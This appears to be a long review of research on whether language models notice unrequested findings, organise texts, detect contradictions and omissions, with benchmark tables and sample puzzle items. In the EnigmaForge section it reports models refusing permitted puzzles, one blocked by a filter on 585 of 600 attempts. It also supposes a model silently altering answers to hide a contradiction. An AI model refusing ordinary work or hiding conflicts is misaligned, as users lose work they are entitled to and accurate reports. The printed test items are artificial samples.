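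The wording of a short story can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that people expect a speaker to mention things for a reason, so describing a scene in words makes every detail seem relevant. In a two-sentence story, the mould sounds as though it will matter, and a reader might expect Mary to find it. But most entries in a maintenance log are routine, so the fact that something was logged is weak evidence that it matters.

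### Findings nobody requested

In one experiment, people counting basketball passes in a video fail to notice someone walking through in a gorilla suit. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it affects experts too. When researchers put a small gorilla into chest scans, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on language models.

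Shin built 64 short radiology texts from templates. Each described a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and one unrelated dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a collapsed lung can stop the heart from filling. The focused instruction was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings. Two language models judged whether each reply mentioned the dangerous finding.

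In a second experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images, making 48 in all. The models had to count the pairs of ribs or, under the open instruction, describe everything they saw.

| Model | Reported the dangerous finding during the nodule work-up | Reported the star while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
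| Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Under the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every text and the star in 79% to 96% of the images.

The text result is stronger than the image result. The open instruction for the images told the models to include "anything unexpected or artificial", which is close to telling them that there is something artificial to find. With that instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the unaltered images, compared with none when it was counting ribs. A star on an X-ray is also harmless, so leaving it out of a rib count is not a serious failure.

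The first text results probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply and may have missed later mentions of the dangerous finding. In a rerun three weeks later, they read complete replies, and the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of the texts, up from 8% to 9%. The models could also have changed between the two runs.

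Shin calls the difference between the two instructions the inattentional gap. For one model and one text, let *O* be 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding under the open instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let *F* be the same for the focused instruction. Then

gap = *O* − *F*.

A model's overall gap is the average over the texts for which *O* is 1. The other texts are excluded because the model may be unable to recognise the finding in them. GPT-4o reported about 5 of the 64 findings under the focused instruction and essentially all of them under the open one, so its gap is about 59/64, or 0.92. This gap measures how much a model leaves out of its reply because the request is narrow, whereas the format gap measures how much stating a question helps a model find the information requested.

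The definition works well when a model reports nearly everything under the open instruction, as with the texts. Otherwise, the average also includes ordinary inconsistency. If a model mentioned a faint disc in 70% of images under each instruction, with the images varying at random, it would mention the disc while counting ribs in only 70% of the images where it had done so under the open instruction. The gap would be 0.30 even though the instruction had no effect. For the images, the plain reporting rates are therefore a safer guide.

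Shin also gave 24 of the texts to three larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the dangerous findings under the narrower instructions. GPT-5 reported none under the focused instruction, but it ran out of space so often that Shin could compare only nine texts. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding in 96% of the texts in one run with the focused instruction, and in one reply it called the finding something it "can't ethically ignore".

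Opus 4.8 was the newest of the seven models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already old when Shin tested them in June 2026. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the models people use now. Newer models weren't always better, though, since GPT-5 came out after GPT-4o and did no better on the few texts that counted.

### Following instructions or failing to notice

None of this necessarily reflects poor understanding. A model that is asked for a nodule work-up and returns one has followed its instructions. The same model reports the collapsed lung when asked for everything, so it can evidently recognize that the finding is significant. In one of Shin's conditions, the models were told to report only the nodule. The four models in the table did so every time, which shows little beyond their ability to follow instructions.

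Another of Shin's experiments fits this explanation. Replies to a single narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. When there were three questions, replies averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of the texts. If the narrow task had stopped Haiku from recognising the finding, two more questions about the nodule shouldn't have helped. It seems more likely that Haiku judged how long a reply the user wanted and left out the rest. This doesn't explain everything, because the OpenAI models never mentioned the finding, however many questions they were asked.

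Shin replies that instructions cause the human errors too. People miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when their question was whether the patient had a melanoma. On this view, obedience and inattentional blindness are compatible explanations, because the instruction causes the narrow focus. Shin adds that obedience makes the danger worse, since a model that follows a badly chosen question more faithfully will leave out more.

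The comparison with people is imperfect. Someone who missed the gorilla is usually surprised to hear about it, which is good evidence that they never noticed it. When a model doesn't mention a finding, it may have overlooked it or left it out on purpose. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't show which, because it still has the text and can read it again. Shin leaves the question open, describing the effect as one on what models report, not on what they can perceive.

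Still, understanding a request includes understanding what the person would want to know. A doctor who requests a detailed work-up of a nodule also wants to hear about a collapsed lung, and would be appalled if a colleague didn't mention it. "It did what it was told" is therefore a weak defence for leaving it out. The defence is much stronger for the rib count, or for software that extracts nodule sizes into a spreadsheet and has no place for anything else.

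Whichever explanation is right, a good score on requested findings doesn't predict what a model will report without being asked. In the rerun, the four models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases. GPT-4o completed 88% of its work-ups but left out the dangerous finding in 80% of the texts. All of the models could report that finding on request, but the share of texts in which they reported it unprompted ranged from under a tenth to almost all. A hospital that compared them only on nodule questions could not have told which ones would mention the collapsed lung.

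### Cues that the answer depends on

The instruction-following defence doesn't apply if the model needs the unmentioned fact to answer the question correctly. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 2,246 multiple-choice items of this kind for *MixRea*. They took short stories with several questions each, used one question as the stated task, and had GPT-4o write the substance of another into the story as a cue.

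An invented item shows the form. Ann is going for a walk, and the story mentions dark clouds. The question is what she will do if she is hungry. The options are:

- (a) She buys a sandwich and takes an umbrella.
- (b) She buys a sandwich and leaves her umbrella at home.
- (c) She skips lunch and takes an umbrella.
- (d) She buys a sandwich and phones her sister.

The best answer is (a), because it fits both the question and the clouds. Option (b) contradicts the cue, (c) gets the stated part wrong, and (d) ignores the cue.

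Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 21 models, answering 67.9% of items correctly. The component scores that Cai and colleagues report imply that it chose the contradictory option 14.1% of the time, the one that ignored the cue 9.4%, and the one that got the stated part wrong 8.6%. So it got the stated part right in more than 91% of items, and nearly three-quarters of its errors involved the cue.

A model that didn't use the clouds as a cue would be equally likely to choose (a), (b) or (d), so it would be right about a third of the time. Gemini was right twice as often, so it must have used the cue in many of the items. Cai and colleagues count only choices like (d) as ignoring the cue, which gives rates of 9% to 21% across the models. The true rates could be higher, because a model that ignored the cue could also have chosen (a) or (b).

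They also report that Gemini got every item right for only 42.8% of the stories, and take this as a sign of instability. The figure is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because each story has at least two items, and 3.3 on average. A model that got 68% of items right, with its errors scattered at random, would get every item right for between 27% and 46% of the stories.

MixRea comes closer to testing noticing than an ordinary reading benchmark does, but its answer options reveal much of what the reader is supposed to notice. All four options in the example mention an umbrella or a phone call, neither of which relates to hunger, so a careful reader would go back to the story to find out why they are there. EnigmaForge removes that help in some runs by giving no question at all.

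### Asking for a second look

Cai and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a prompt that made models look for connections they might have missed between the story, the question and the options. It raised accuracy by only about one to five points.

Shin had more success with a second model. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports on 24 of the texts and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Shin then gave Sonnet 4.6 each text with its report and told it to flag any clinically critical finding the report had left out, and it caught all 24.

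A reviewer that objected to every report would have caught them all too, so Shin also tested the model on 24 similar texts with no dangerous finding. It raised a false alarm on three, or 12.5%. In one, it questioned the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and in the other two it flagged that the report hadn't mentioned normal or unchanged results. It didn't invent an emergency in any of them. With so few texts, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 32%.

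Even a 12.5% false alarm rate would be a burden if dangerous findings are rare. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 contain a dangerous finding that nobody asked about. A reviewer that caught all 10 would also raise about 124 false alarms on the other 990 scans, or about 12 for every real one. Doctors who have to check that many soon stop taking them seriously. The false alarms may still be worth accepting for a condition that can kill within the hour, especially if the reviewer can rank its alarms by urgency.

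The reviewer works because someone decided in advance that it should look for critical omissions. That decision is easy in medicine because doctors broadly agree on which findings are emergencies. The manager of the lift could set up a similar check for safety faults. It would probably catch the brake linings, but it wouldn't cover a supplier who bills twice for the same part.

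## Organising a text into one account

A test could ask when the mechanic in the lift log ordered the brake linings (2 March), when the mechanic fitted them (12 March), when the supplier rang (19 March), and whether the linings had shipped by then (no). A model that gives these answers scores 100%, but it may not have noticed that the log has the linings fitted before they shipped. Each question identifies one entry and what to look for in it, so the model doesn't have to work out that a part must ship before anyone can fit it.

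Psychologists call a reader's connected account of a text a situation model. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) describes it as a network of relations that links the text to what the reader already knows. Building one requires local coherence, which means that a sentence fits the ones just before it, and global coherence, which means that it also fits what the reader learned much earlier. Each entry in the lift log is consistent with the entries next to it, so a reader who checks only local coherence will miss the problem.

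Getting dates right is a separate skill from working out how they depend on each other. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) ran two programs on 41 contracts. One used hand-written rules and worked out 486 dates, but it found only 11 links between them, such as a deadline that falls 30 days after a notice. The other, a language model, worked out 95 dates and found 92 links. Only 19 of the model's links allowed a calculation, and four of those passed a check against the source.

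Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a model's answers to related questions could all be true at once. They wrote 390 case files, each with five to eight questions. Their method checks the answers for contradictions and has the model revise them. It raised the share of cases with fully consistent answers from 0.56 to 0.94, but accuracy on individual questions hardly changed, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

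With those case files, any contradiction is the model's mistake. But the lift log contradicts itself, so the four correct answers conflict. A model that changed one without flagging the change, to make the answers agree, would hide the contradiction in the log.

Comparing answers two at a time doesn't always work either. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) points out that every pair of claims can be compatible even when the whole set isn't. Suppose one note implies that a part arrived before an inspection, another that the inspection came before the repair, and a third that the repair came before the part arrived. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

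### Deciding what a reader should understand

One remedy is to decide, before writing any questions, what a reader should understand from a text. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that benchmark builders instead look for questions that are hard for current systems. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look difficult. A medical or legal application needs particular facts from a text, whether finding them takes no steps of inference or seven.

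The difficulty of a benchmark's questions is also a poor guide to how much of a text they cover. People rarely ask questions whose answers seem obvious to them, and exam writers leave such questions out too, although a machine may get them wrong. When benchmark builders start with a search query and then find a passage to match, the question covers only a small part of the passage.

Dunietz and colleagues don't object to testing comprehension with questions, but they complain that nobody chooses the content of the questions systematically. They accept multiple choice only as a short-term measure, because the options give hints.

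For stories, they propose a template of understanding, a set of general questions that a reader should be able to answer about any story:

- **Space.** Where are the people and things at each point?
- **Time.** What happens, and in what order?
- **Cause.** How do events and conditions lead to later ones?
- **Motive.** How do the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions?

These four come from psychological research on what people keep track of when they read stories. The team presents them as a minimum, since they leave out things such as a story's message.

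An annotator's answers about a story make up a record of understanding. In one example story, it is raining when Allie arrives, and a dog called Rover runs out of the door. He barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back inside. The annotator records that Rover is in the yard from when he runs out until he runs back in, and that it is still raining at the end.

Explaining why Rover runs inside takes longer. In the record, the annotator compares what he did with what would have happened if he had stayed put. Running inside will put him indoors, because running to a place gets you there. He won't get wet indoors, because rain falls on things that are outside. He would rather stay dry, because most dogs don't like getting wet. The annotator keeps explaining each step until only facts from the story and general knowledge remain.

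Few people would put these statements in a reading test, but they depend on one another in a way that the answers to a typical set of questions don't. The motive makes sense only if the reader has also understood that Rover was in the yard while it was raining.

To try out the idea, the team wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. The questions formed 98 groups, and the questions in each group asked for the same information in at least two ways. A group counted as correct only if every answer in it was right.

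| | Single questions | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| Two people, average | 96% | 93% |
| Chance | 15% | 4% |

XLNet, one of the leading models at the time, had scored about 82% on RACE itself. Asking twice lowered its score by 17 points and people's scores by three, so many of its correct answers were probably luck or word matching. But the team wrote wrong options that reused words from the passage to mislead a system that matches words, which comes close to the practice they criticise. Some of the drop from 82% must come from those options rather than from better coverage. Two stories and one model from 2019 are also limited evidence, and a current model would probably do much better.

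The template is still useful because its questions are broad. "What happened, and in what order?" gives no hint that anything is wrong with the lift log, but a complete answer has to say that the linings were shipped after they were fitted.

### Building a table from several documents

Some newer tests require structured output instead of separate answers. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Dots*, give a model up to 13 documents and ask for one table. Their benchmark has 447 tables drawn from company reports, court judgments, research papers and medical case reports. The prompt specifies the columns, but the model must work out the rows. A judgment with three defendants, for instance, needs three rows. Some cells require a calculation, such as a growth rate.

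To score a table, a grading model matches its rows and columns with those of a reference table and gives each matched cell between 0 and 1 for how well its meaning agrees. If *S* is the sum of those scores, *M* the number of cells in the model's table and *N* the number in the reference, then

Cell F1 = 2*S* / (*M* + *N*).

A model that returns 40 cells when the reference has 50, with scores that add up to 27, gets 54/90, or 0.60.

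The 12 models in the current version of the study scored between 36.7% and 42.7%. They found 80% to 90% of the rows but filled only 45% to 56% of the cells. In the cells they filled, they scored 81% to 96% on numbers copied from the text and 15% to 30% on summaries of text.

In one medical table, Claude Opus 4.6 included all the right rows and columns but filled two of the rows with the details of the same 34-year-old patient. It would have answered a question about that patient correctly, so a test of separate facts could easily miss that it had attached details to the wrong people.

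The low scores have other causes too. For 19% of the cells in the financial tables, the evidence appears only after the first 128,000 tokens, which is about as much as most of the models could read. A graduate student who completed 16 of the benchmark's tables with search tools scored 92.9 on the financial ones and 85.8 on the legal ones, but only 42.4 on the academic ones and 34.0 on the medical ones. The student wasn't a specialist in the last two fields, but scores that low still suggest that the tasks demand a lot of expertise or that the grading is strict. A model's low score on those tables is therefore weak evidence that it can't organise a text.

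### Table headings as questions

Giving a model the column headings for a table is much like giving it questions. Filling in "Age" for a patient amounts to answering "How old was this patient?", so a table with five rows and ten columns is close to 50 separate questions. The model still has to work out the rows and keep each one about a single patient, but whoever supplied the headings has already decided what is worth recording.

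Zhong and colleagues tested three models on the medical tables with and without the headings:

| Model | Cell F1 without headings | Cell F1 with headings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 17.2 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.3 | 23.4 |

These gains don't show how much the headings helped the models organise the material, because the headings also helped the grader. The grading program could read 91% to 96% of the tables when the models were given the headings, but only 53% to 68% when they weren't. Without the headings, it could also reject a good table. Asked about patients with two inflammatory diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a row for each patient, with columns for age, sex and the order of the diagnoses. Zhong and colleagues describe this table as clinically reasonable, but it scored zero because the reference grouped the patients and had mostly different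 columns. When given the reference's headings, the model scored 0.64.

The right headings would almost solve the problem in the lift log. A table of parts with columns for "ordered", "shipped" and "fitted" would show the conflict in a single row. A model that fills in this table has organised the log, but whoever chose the headings already knew which comparison mattered.

### When the model makes its own table

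A model can also build a table as a step towards an answer. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that resembles the lift log on a much larger scale, with 700 memos. Fifteen of them contradict the rest, though none looks wrong by itself. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, and another gives her a class on Monday at 9 a.m. Together they contradict a third, which puts the teacher of Algebra 101 on Friday at 2 p.m. The model gets credit only if it identifies exactly the right 15 memos.

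GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time when it read all the memos in its prompt. When it used software that let it collect the facts in a table and check them with a short program, it succeeded every time, at half the cost. When it instead searched for memos with similar meanings, it succeeded only 6% of the time, because the search rarely retrieved all the facts needed to expose a contradiction.

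This is strong evidence that a current model can organise scattered facts, and that a low score from a single reading may understate what it can do. But as in LongBench Pro, the task includes an instruction to look for contradictions. The relationships in the memos are also simple enough to fit into a table, which may not be true of those in a mechanic's notes.

### Counting across a long text

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler kind of organising. Half of the benchmark consists of long lists of short texts that are easy to classify, such as messages that may be spam. The questions cover, for example, which category is the most common or whether one became more common after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of live *Dungeons & Dragons* games, with questions about totals, such as how many spells the players cast. Fans had already counted these by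 hand.

The answers are short so that they are easy to grade. A numerical answer that is off by *d* scores 0.75 to the power *d*, so an error of one scores 0.75 and an error of ten scores less than 0.06.

Most models scored below 50% on texts of 128,000 tokens. Giving them the correct category for every short text raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant short texts and adding them up. But some models scored badly because they left questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions about short texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space on 64% of them.

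Newer models do better. Pham and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 of the short-text questions by reading alone, and 86% with the software that had solved the memo task.

Unlike a needle test, Oolong often requires a model to use nearly all of the text. But the question specifies the categories and what to count, and a correct total doesn't show that the model understands how any two items are related.

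### Reading before the question is known

A reader who doesn't know what they will be asked about a text has to keep an account of it that can serve many purposes. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by shortening a text for one known question and then asking other questions about what was left. Their main experiment used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading benchmark with several questions about each paragraph.

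One paragraph is about the Russian poet Pushkin. The known question is whether he was a published author with a reputation in literary circles, and the first two sentences answer it. A method that keeps only those two sentences can't answer a later question about what happened to him in 1820.

In a comparison where every method kept the same number of tokens, choosing sentences for the known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over deleting sentences at random. On the later questions it made no detectable difference. These are the results for later questions when GPT-6 Luna read a quarter of each text:

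| What the model read | Accuracy on later questions |
|---|---|
| Random sentences | 68.3% |
| Sentences chosen for the known question | 67.9% |
| Random words | 70.8% |
| Words chosen by LLMLingua-2 | 80.8% |
| Half chosen sentences, half LLMLingua-2 words | 76.6% |

The model had to accept or reject candidate answers, and rejecting all of them would have scored about 56%. With the full text, the model scored about 88%.

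LLMLingua-2 deletes less informative words from a text without seeing any question. It kept 48% of the content words in the evidence for later questions, compared with 26% for randomly chosen sentences. This helps to explain its lead, but it also shows that the test mostly rewards keeping material rather than connecting it, because deleting these words does not make the text better organised.

Summaries come closer to an organised account. Two language models summarised each paragraph, either for the known question or for any questions that might come later. On later questions, the general summaries beat random sentences by 7.6 and 10.9 points, but did slightly worse than LLMLingua-2. Summaries written for the known question did worse than random sentences on later questions for one model, and no better for the other. A summary that is excellent for one question can therefore be of little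 use for the next.

This doesn't hold for every kind of text. On reports of clinical trials, choosing sentences for a known claim also helped with later claims, and it beat LLMLingua-2 by 12.2 points when each method kept about a quarter of the text. On records of a customer-service program, choosing passages for the known step kept the exact order or product number that a later step needed in 66% of cases, compared with 52% for LLMLingua-2.

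### Scoring the evidence separately from the answer

A final answer doesn't show whether a model found the right material or put it together well. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) have a model first quote the passages that bear on the question, then summarise them, then answer. They measure what share of the reference passages it quotes and how closely its summary matches a reference summary.

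These measures can distinguish models with similar final-answer scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.1 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 41.6 across seven benchmarks. Claude found more of the evidence (56.3% of the reference passages, against 49.0% for Kimi), but Kimi's summaries were closer to the reference (32.5, against 23.9 for Claude).

Xia and colleagues also trained their own model to work this way, then hid the output of one of its first two stages while it answered. Hiding the quoted evidence lowered its average score by 4.3 points, and hiding the summary lowered it by 8.5. They conclude that a model has to combine the evidence as well as find it. That is plausible, but the model had the question when it wrote each summary, so the summary may already have contained the answer. Each summary also covered only what mattered to that question.

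### Several good accounts of one text

That study scores summaries by counting the words that two summaries share in the same order, so its measure has the usual weakness of word-overlap scores. Organised accounts are also harder to score because two accurate accounts of the same events can group them differently or stop at different levels of detail.

In a study by Dunietz and colleagues, five annotators wrote records for 12 stories. The annotators generally agreed on what happened and why, but they differed on which unstated events to include and how to divide an explanation into steps. The team suggests borrowing the pyramid method from research on summaries. Several people write accounts, someone lists the separate facts in them, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of people who included it. An account can then score well whatever its wording or order.

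For the lift log, this method could give too little credit for noticing the conflict. Suppose all five annotators report that the mechanic fitted new linings, four report the worn ones, two mention the supplier's call and one points out the conflict. The weights are then 5, 4, 2 and 1, so an account that covers only the first two facts gets 9 of the 12 points. A builder could ask an expert to set the weights instead, but the score would then depend on that expert's view of what matters.

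Dunietz and colleagues also suggest showing judges two accounts side by side, which makes it easier to see what one of them leaves out. Judges don't need a reference account for this, but the comparison helps only if one account includes what the other omits. If both omit the conflict in the lift log, a judge who hasn't studied the log may miss it too.

A third option is to score an account by what someone can do with it, as Yao and colleagues do with later questions. The builder could give a reader the model's account without the lift log and ask what linings are on the lift's brakes today. If the account contained only "new linings fitted on 12 March", the reader would answer confidently and might be wrong. If it also included the supplier's call, the reader would have a reason to check, whether the account was a table, a timeline or two plain sentences.

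## Tests that hide the problem or withhold facts

Test builders can give a model less help in two ways. They can supply all the material but no specific question, as when the building manager hands over the whole lift log and asks what, if anything, needs attention. Or they can ask a specific question but withhold facts that the answer depends on. For example, the manager might ask whether the lift has new brake linings but provide a log without the 19 March entry. Nothing in that log looks wrong, so a model will find the problem only if it checks with the supplier unprompted.

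Hiding the question tests whether a model can notice the problem and organise the information, while withholding facts tests whether it can work out what it doesn't know and how to find out.

### How EnigmaForge makes a puzzle

In EnigmaForge, the benchmark of logic puzzles buried in old documents, a program makes each puzzle in five steps:

1. It invents a small world made up of unknowns, such as whose mark is on a crate, and picks a value for each one.
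2. It derives clues from those values and adds more until only one solution fits them all. It then drops the clues it can spare, starting with those that state a value outright, so that solving the puzzle takes more inference.
3. It proves that the solution is the only one. To do this, it adds the condition "the intended solution is wrong" to the clues and searches for any set of values that satisfies everything. If there is none, no other solution exists. A second program tries every combination by brute force, and the generator discards the puzzle if the two disagree.
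4. It removes each clue in turn and confirms that a second solution then appears, which shows that the puzzle needs every clue.
5. It turns the clues into letters, receipts and logbook entries, and adds a few misleading documents.

The smallest puzzles have eight unknowns and the largest have 42. Eisner prints one of the smallest, a shipping record with ten numbered fragments. Eight of them are clues, which amount to this:

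1. The broker's stamp and the chandlery invoice agree. (A chandlery sells supplies for ships.)
2. The harbour manifest matches the consignment tag.
3. If the crate mark is Halden's, the watch rotation is 4.
4. The crate mark is Halden's.
5. The tide-table entry is Ansel's.
6. The consignment tag is Juno's.
7. The chandlery invoice reads 3.
8. The ballast slip is Halden's.

The other two fragments hint that somebody never paid the harbour fee, which has no bearing on the solution.

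A solver can copy five of the eight values straight from the clues. The other three take one step each: clues 3 and 4 give a watch rotation of 4, clues 1 and 7 give a broker's stamp of 3, and clues 2 and 6 put Juno's name on the harbour manifest. Without clue 7, the invoice and the stamp could show any number as long as they matched, so the puzzle would have several solutions.

The model doesn't get this list of clues. Clue 8, for instance, is a pencil note on the back of an undated photograph. The only instruction is to work out what the record "ultimately requires you to figure out", and then to figure it out. In the full task, the model also has to take an action, such as registering or holding a consignment, by following a rule in the documents and ignoring the older rule that this one replaced. The printed example has no such rule, so it shows only the part of the task that involves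 recovering facts.

The proof that the puzzle has only one solution covers the logic of the clues but not their wording. Clue 6 reads "Nothing in the record states the consignment tag carried Juno's mark", followed by a remark that the absence is itself the record. In the program, this clue encodes the fact that the tag did carry Juno's mark. A careful reader could easily conclude that nobody knows whose mark it was, and would then find more than one solution. Clumsy wording should lower a model's score about equally with and without the question, so it affects the scores more than the difference between them.

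### What happens without the question

Each hidden world appears in three conditions: as documents with the question stated, as documents without the question, and as a formal puzzle with no story. The full test has 600 items from 120 worlds. A program grades the answers by comparing the values and the action with the solution, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. A task counts as a success only if every value and the action are right. A separate F1 score gives partial credit for the values.

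Without the question, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's task success fell by 37 points, the largest drop, and most models lost at least 9 points. Grok-4.6 showed no average loss, with a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. GPT-6 Sol gained 14 points, with an interval of 7.5 to 20.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Eisner suggests that stating the question can hinder a model. But each model ran in only one configuration, and wording the question differently might remove the effect.

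A model whose score doesn't fall when the question is removed may still do poorly at the task. Grok-4.6 solved only 21% of the puzzles without the question, compared with 80% for GPT-6 Astra and 75% for GPT-6 Sol.

Eisner emphasizes how the ranking changes. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on F1 for facts but 14th on task success without the question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from third to 16th. However, these rankings differ in measure as well as condition. On task success across all three conditions, Opus 5.5 was also 14th, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was tenth. Much of the change in ranking therefore comes from requiring a complete solution and the right action, and would probably have happened even with the question stated. The paired differences are better evidence of the question's effect.

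The fact scores are also easy to inflate. A program that only copied directly stated values reached an F1 of 0.737 across the benchmark. In the shipping record, it would find five of the eight values and make no mistakes, so *P* would be 1, *R* 0.625 and F1 0.77.

For 20 of the 25 models, hiding the question lowered the F1 for facts by less than 20 points. Far fewer models could turn those facts into a correct decision, and Eisner concludes that the difficulty has moved from finding the problem to acting on it. But a decision earns credit only if every value is also right. A model that got each value right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all eight right in 66% of the smallest puzzles and all 42 right in only 12% of the largest. Small mistakes about facts could therefore produce low decision scores even if the model always followed the rule correctly. Eisner also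 suspects that the lack of partial credit is responsible for the low scores.

Some of the scores are poor measures of ability. Claude Fable 5.1 finished last, but a content filter blocked 585 of its 600 attempts, and it did very well on the 14 items it answered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted some of the same puzzles in prose. The results by difficulty level are also unreliable. They list GPT-6 Sol's success rate without the question as 95% to 98% at every level, which can't be right if its overall rate is 75%. No people have tried the puzzles, so there is no human score for comparison.

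Models still get some help in the condition without a question. They can tell from the instruction that there is something to work out and that the record contains the answer. They also have to return their values in a form that a program can read. Eisner doesn't show this form, but if it names the unknowns, it guides the model much as column headings do when a model fills in a table.

### Why false alarms must count

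Every EnigmaForge record contains a puzzle, so a model that always assumes there is one will never be wrong. Most maintenance logs contain nothing that needs attention. A model that reported all 15 pairs of entries in the lift log as conflicts would include the real one, but the manager would still have to check every pair to find it.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) makes this point about scientific research. It proposes testing whether a system can find a worthwhile problem in a mixture of observations, failed experiments and inconsistent results, some of which are distractions. An odd measurement may come from a faulty instrument, and a system that starts a research programme for every unexplained result is bad at finding problems. The proposed test would therefore measure precision, the share of reported problems that are real, and give credit for rejecting a false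 anomaly. This is a design for future benchmarks rather than a set of results, but the reasoning applies to any test that doesn't pose a question.

### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test in which half the stories have nothing wrong with them. To make the flawed stories, they had a language model divide short stories from Project Gutenberg into three acts, list facts from the first act, and rewrite each story as if one of those facts were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. One resulting story begins on a late October afternoon, but its characters later walk through morning mist under blooming branches.

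This method doesn't always produce a real contradiction, so a model filtered the stories, and at least three people read each one that remained. They accepted about 70%, which left 207 flawed stories, and the team added 207 unaltered ones. The stories average 731 words.

The task is to detect whether a story contains a continuity error, a detail that contradicts something established earlier. If the model reports one, it must also quote the lines that introduce the error and the lines they contradict. Under the full score, the model gets a flawed story right only if it quotes at least one correct sentence of each kind, and it gets a sound story right if it reports no error.

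| | Flawed stories flagged | Sound stories flagged | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87% | 41% | 0.66 |
| o1 | 42% | 2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0.10 |
| English students | 64% | 12% | 0.68 |
| Always "no error" | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The false-alarm rates in the second column are calculated from the precision and recall that Ahuja and colleagues report. Without these rates, Llama would look like the best model in the table, even though it flagged nearly every story.

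The top three models have almost the same full score but behave very differently. If only one story in 20 had a plot hole, about half of the plot holes o1 reported would be real, compared with about one in eight of those Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported. Someone checking a single important manuscript might still prefer Claude, because o1 missed more than half of the plot holes.

The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, while the models often misread the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction when a character says he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tries on several suits. Models also mistook characters' bluffs and the magic in fairy tales for errors. More reasoning rarely helped, and o3-mini's full score fell from 0.52 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.47 at its highest.

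Some apparent false alarms were correct. People who reviewed errors that models had reported in the unaltered stories agreed with eight of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 and four of o3-mini's 17. Ahuja and colleagues removed those stories before calculating the final scores. Any task this open has the same difficulty, because a model can find a genuine problem that isn't in the answer key.

The team also tried a harder kind of consistent story, made by having GPT-4o add an explanation to a story that contradicted itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on these. They may have responded to the odd detail without taking the explanation into account, but nobody checked that the explanations resolved the contradictions.

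On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model, o1, got a full score of 0.53, while always answering "no error" would have scored 0.51. These results are from early 2025, and current models would probably do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol can find contradictions among 700 memos when it has suitable software.

Unlike EnigmaForge's instruction, the prompt states that a story may or may not contain an error. But it also defines a continuity error and suggests where to look, including character descriptions and timelines. The prompt in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) also defines the fault before asking whether the story has one. Both prompts specify the kind of problem to look for, so these tests come closer to measuring whether a model can locate a problem than whether it can notice one.

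### Noticing what is missing

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two passages in the text, but they can't find an omission that way. Ahuja and colleagues found a damaging omission when they had models summarise fairy tales. In the original story, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so in its summary the dragon falls asleep and then chases the prince.

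*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find what someone has removed from a text. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. The model received the original and the shortened version together and had to list what was missing. The two versions came to about 5,000 tokens on average.

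They scored the answers with F1 because recall alone would be too easy to exploit. A model that copied the entire original would include every missing line, for a recall of 1, but only a tenth of its answer would be correct, so its F1 would be 0.18.

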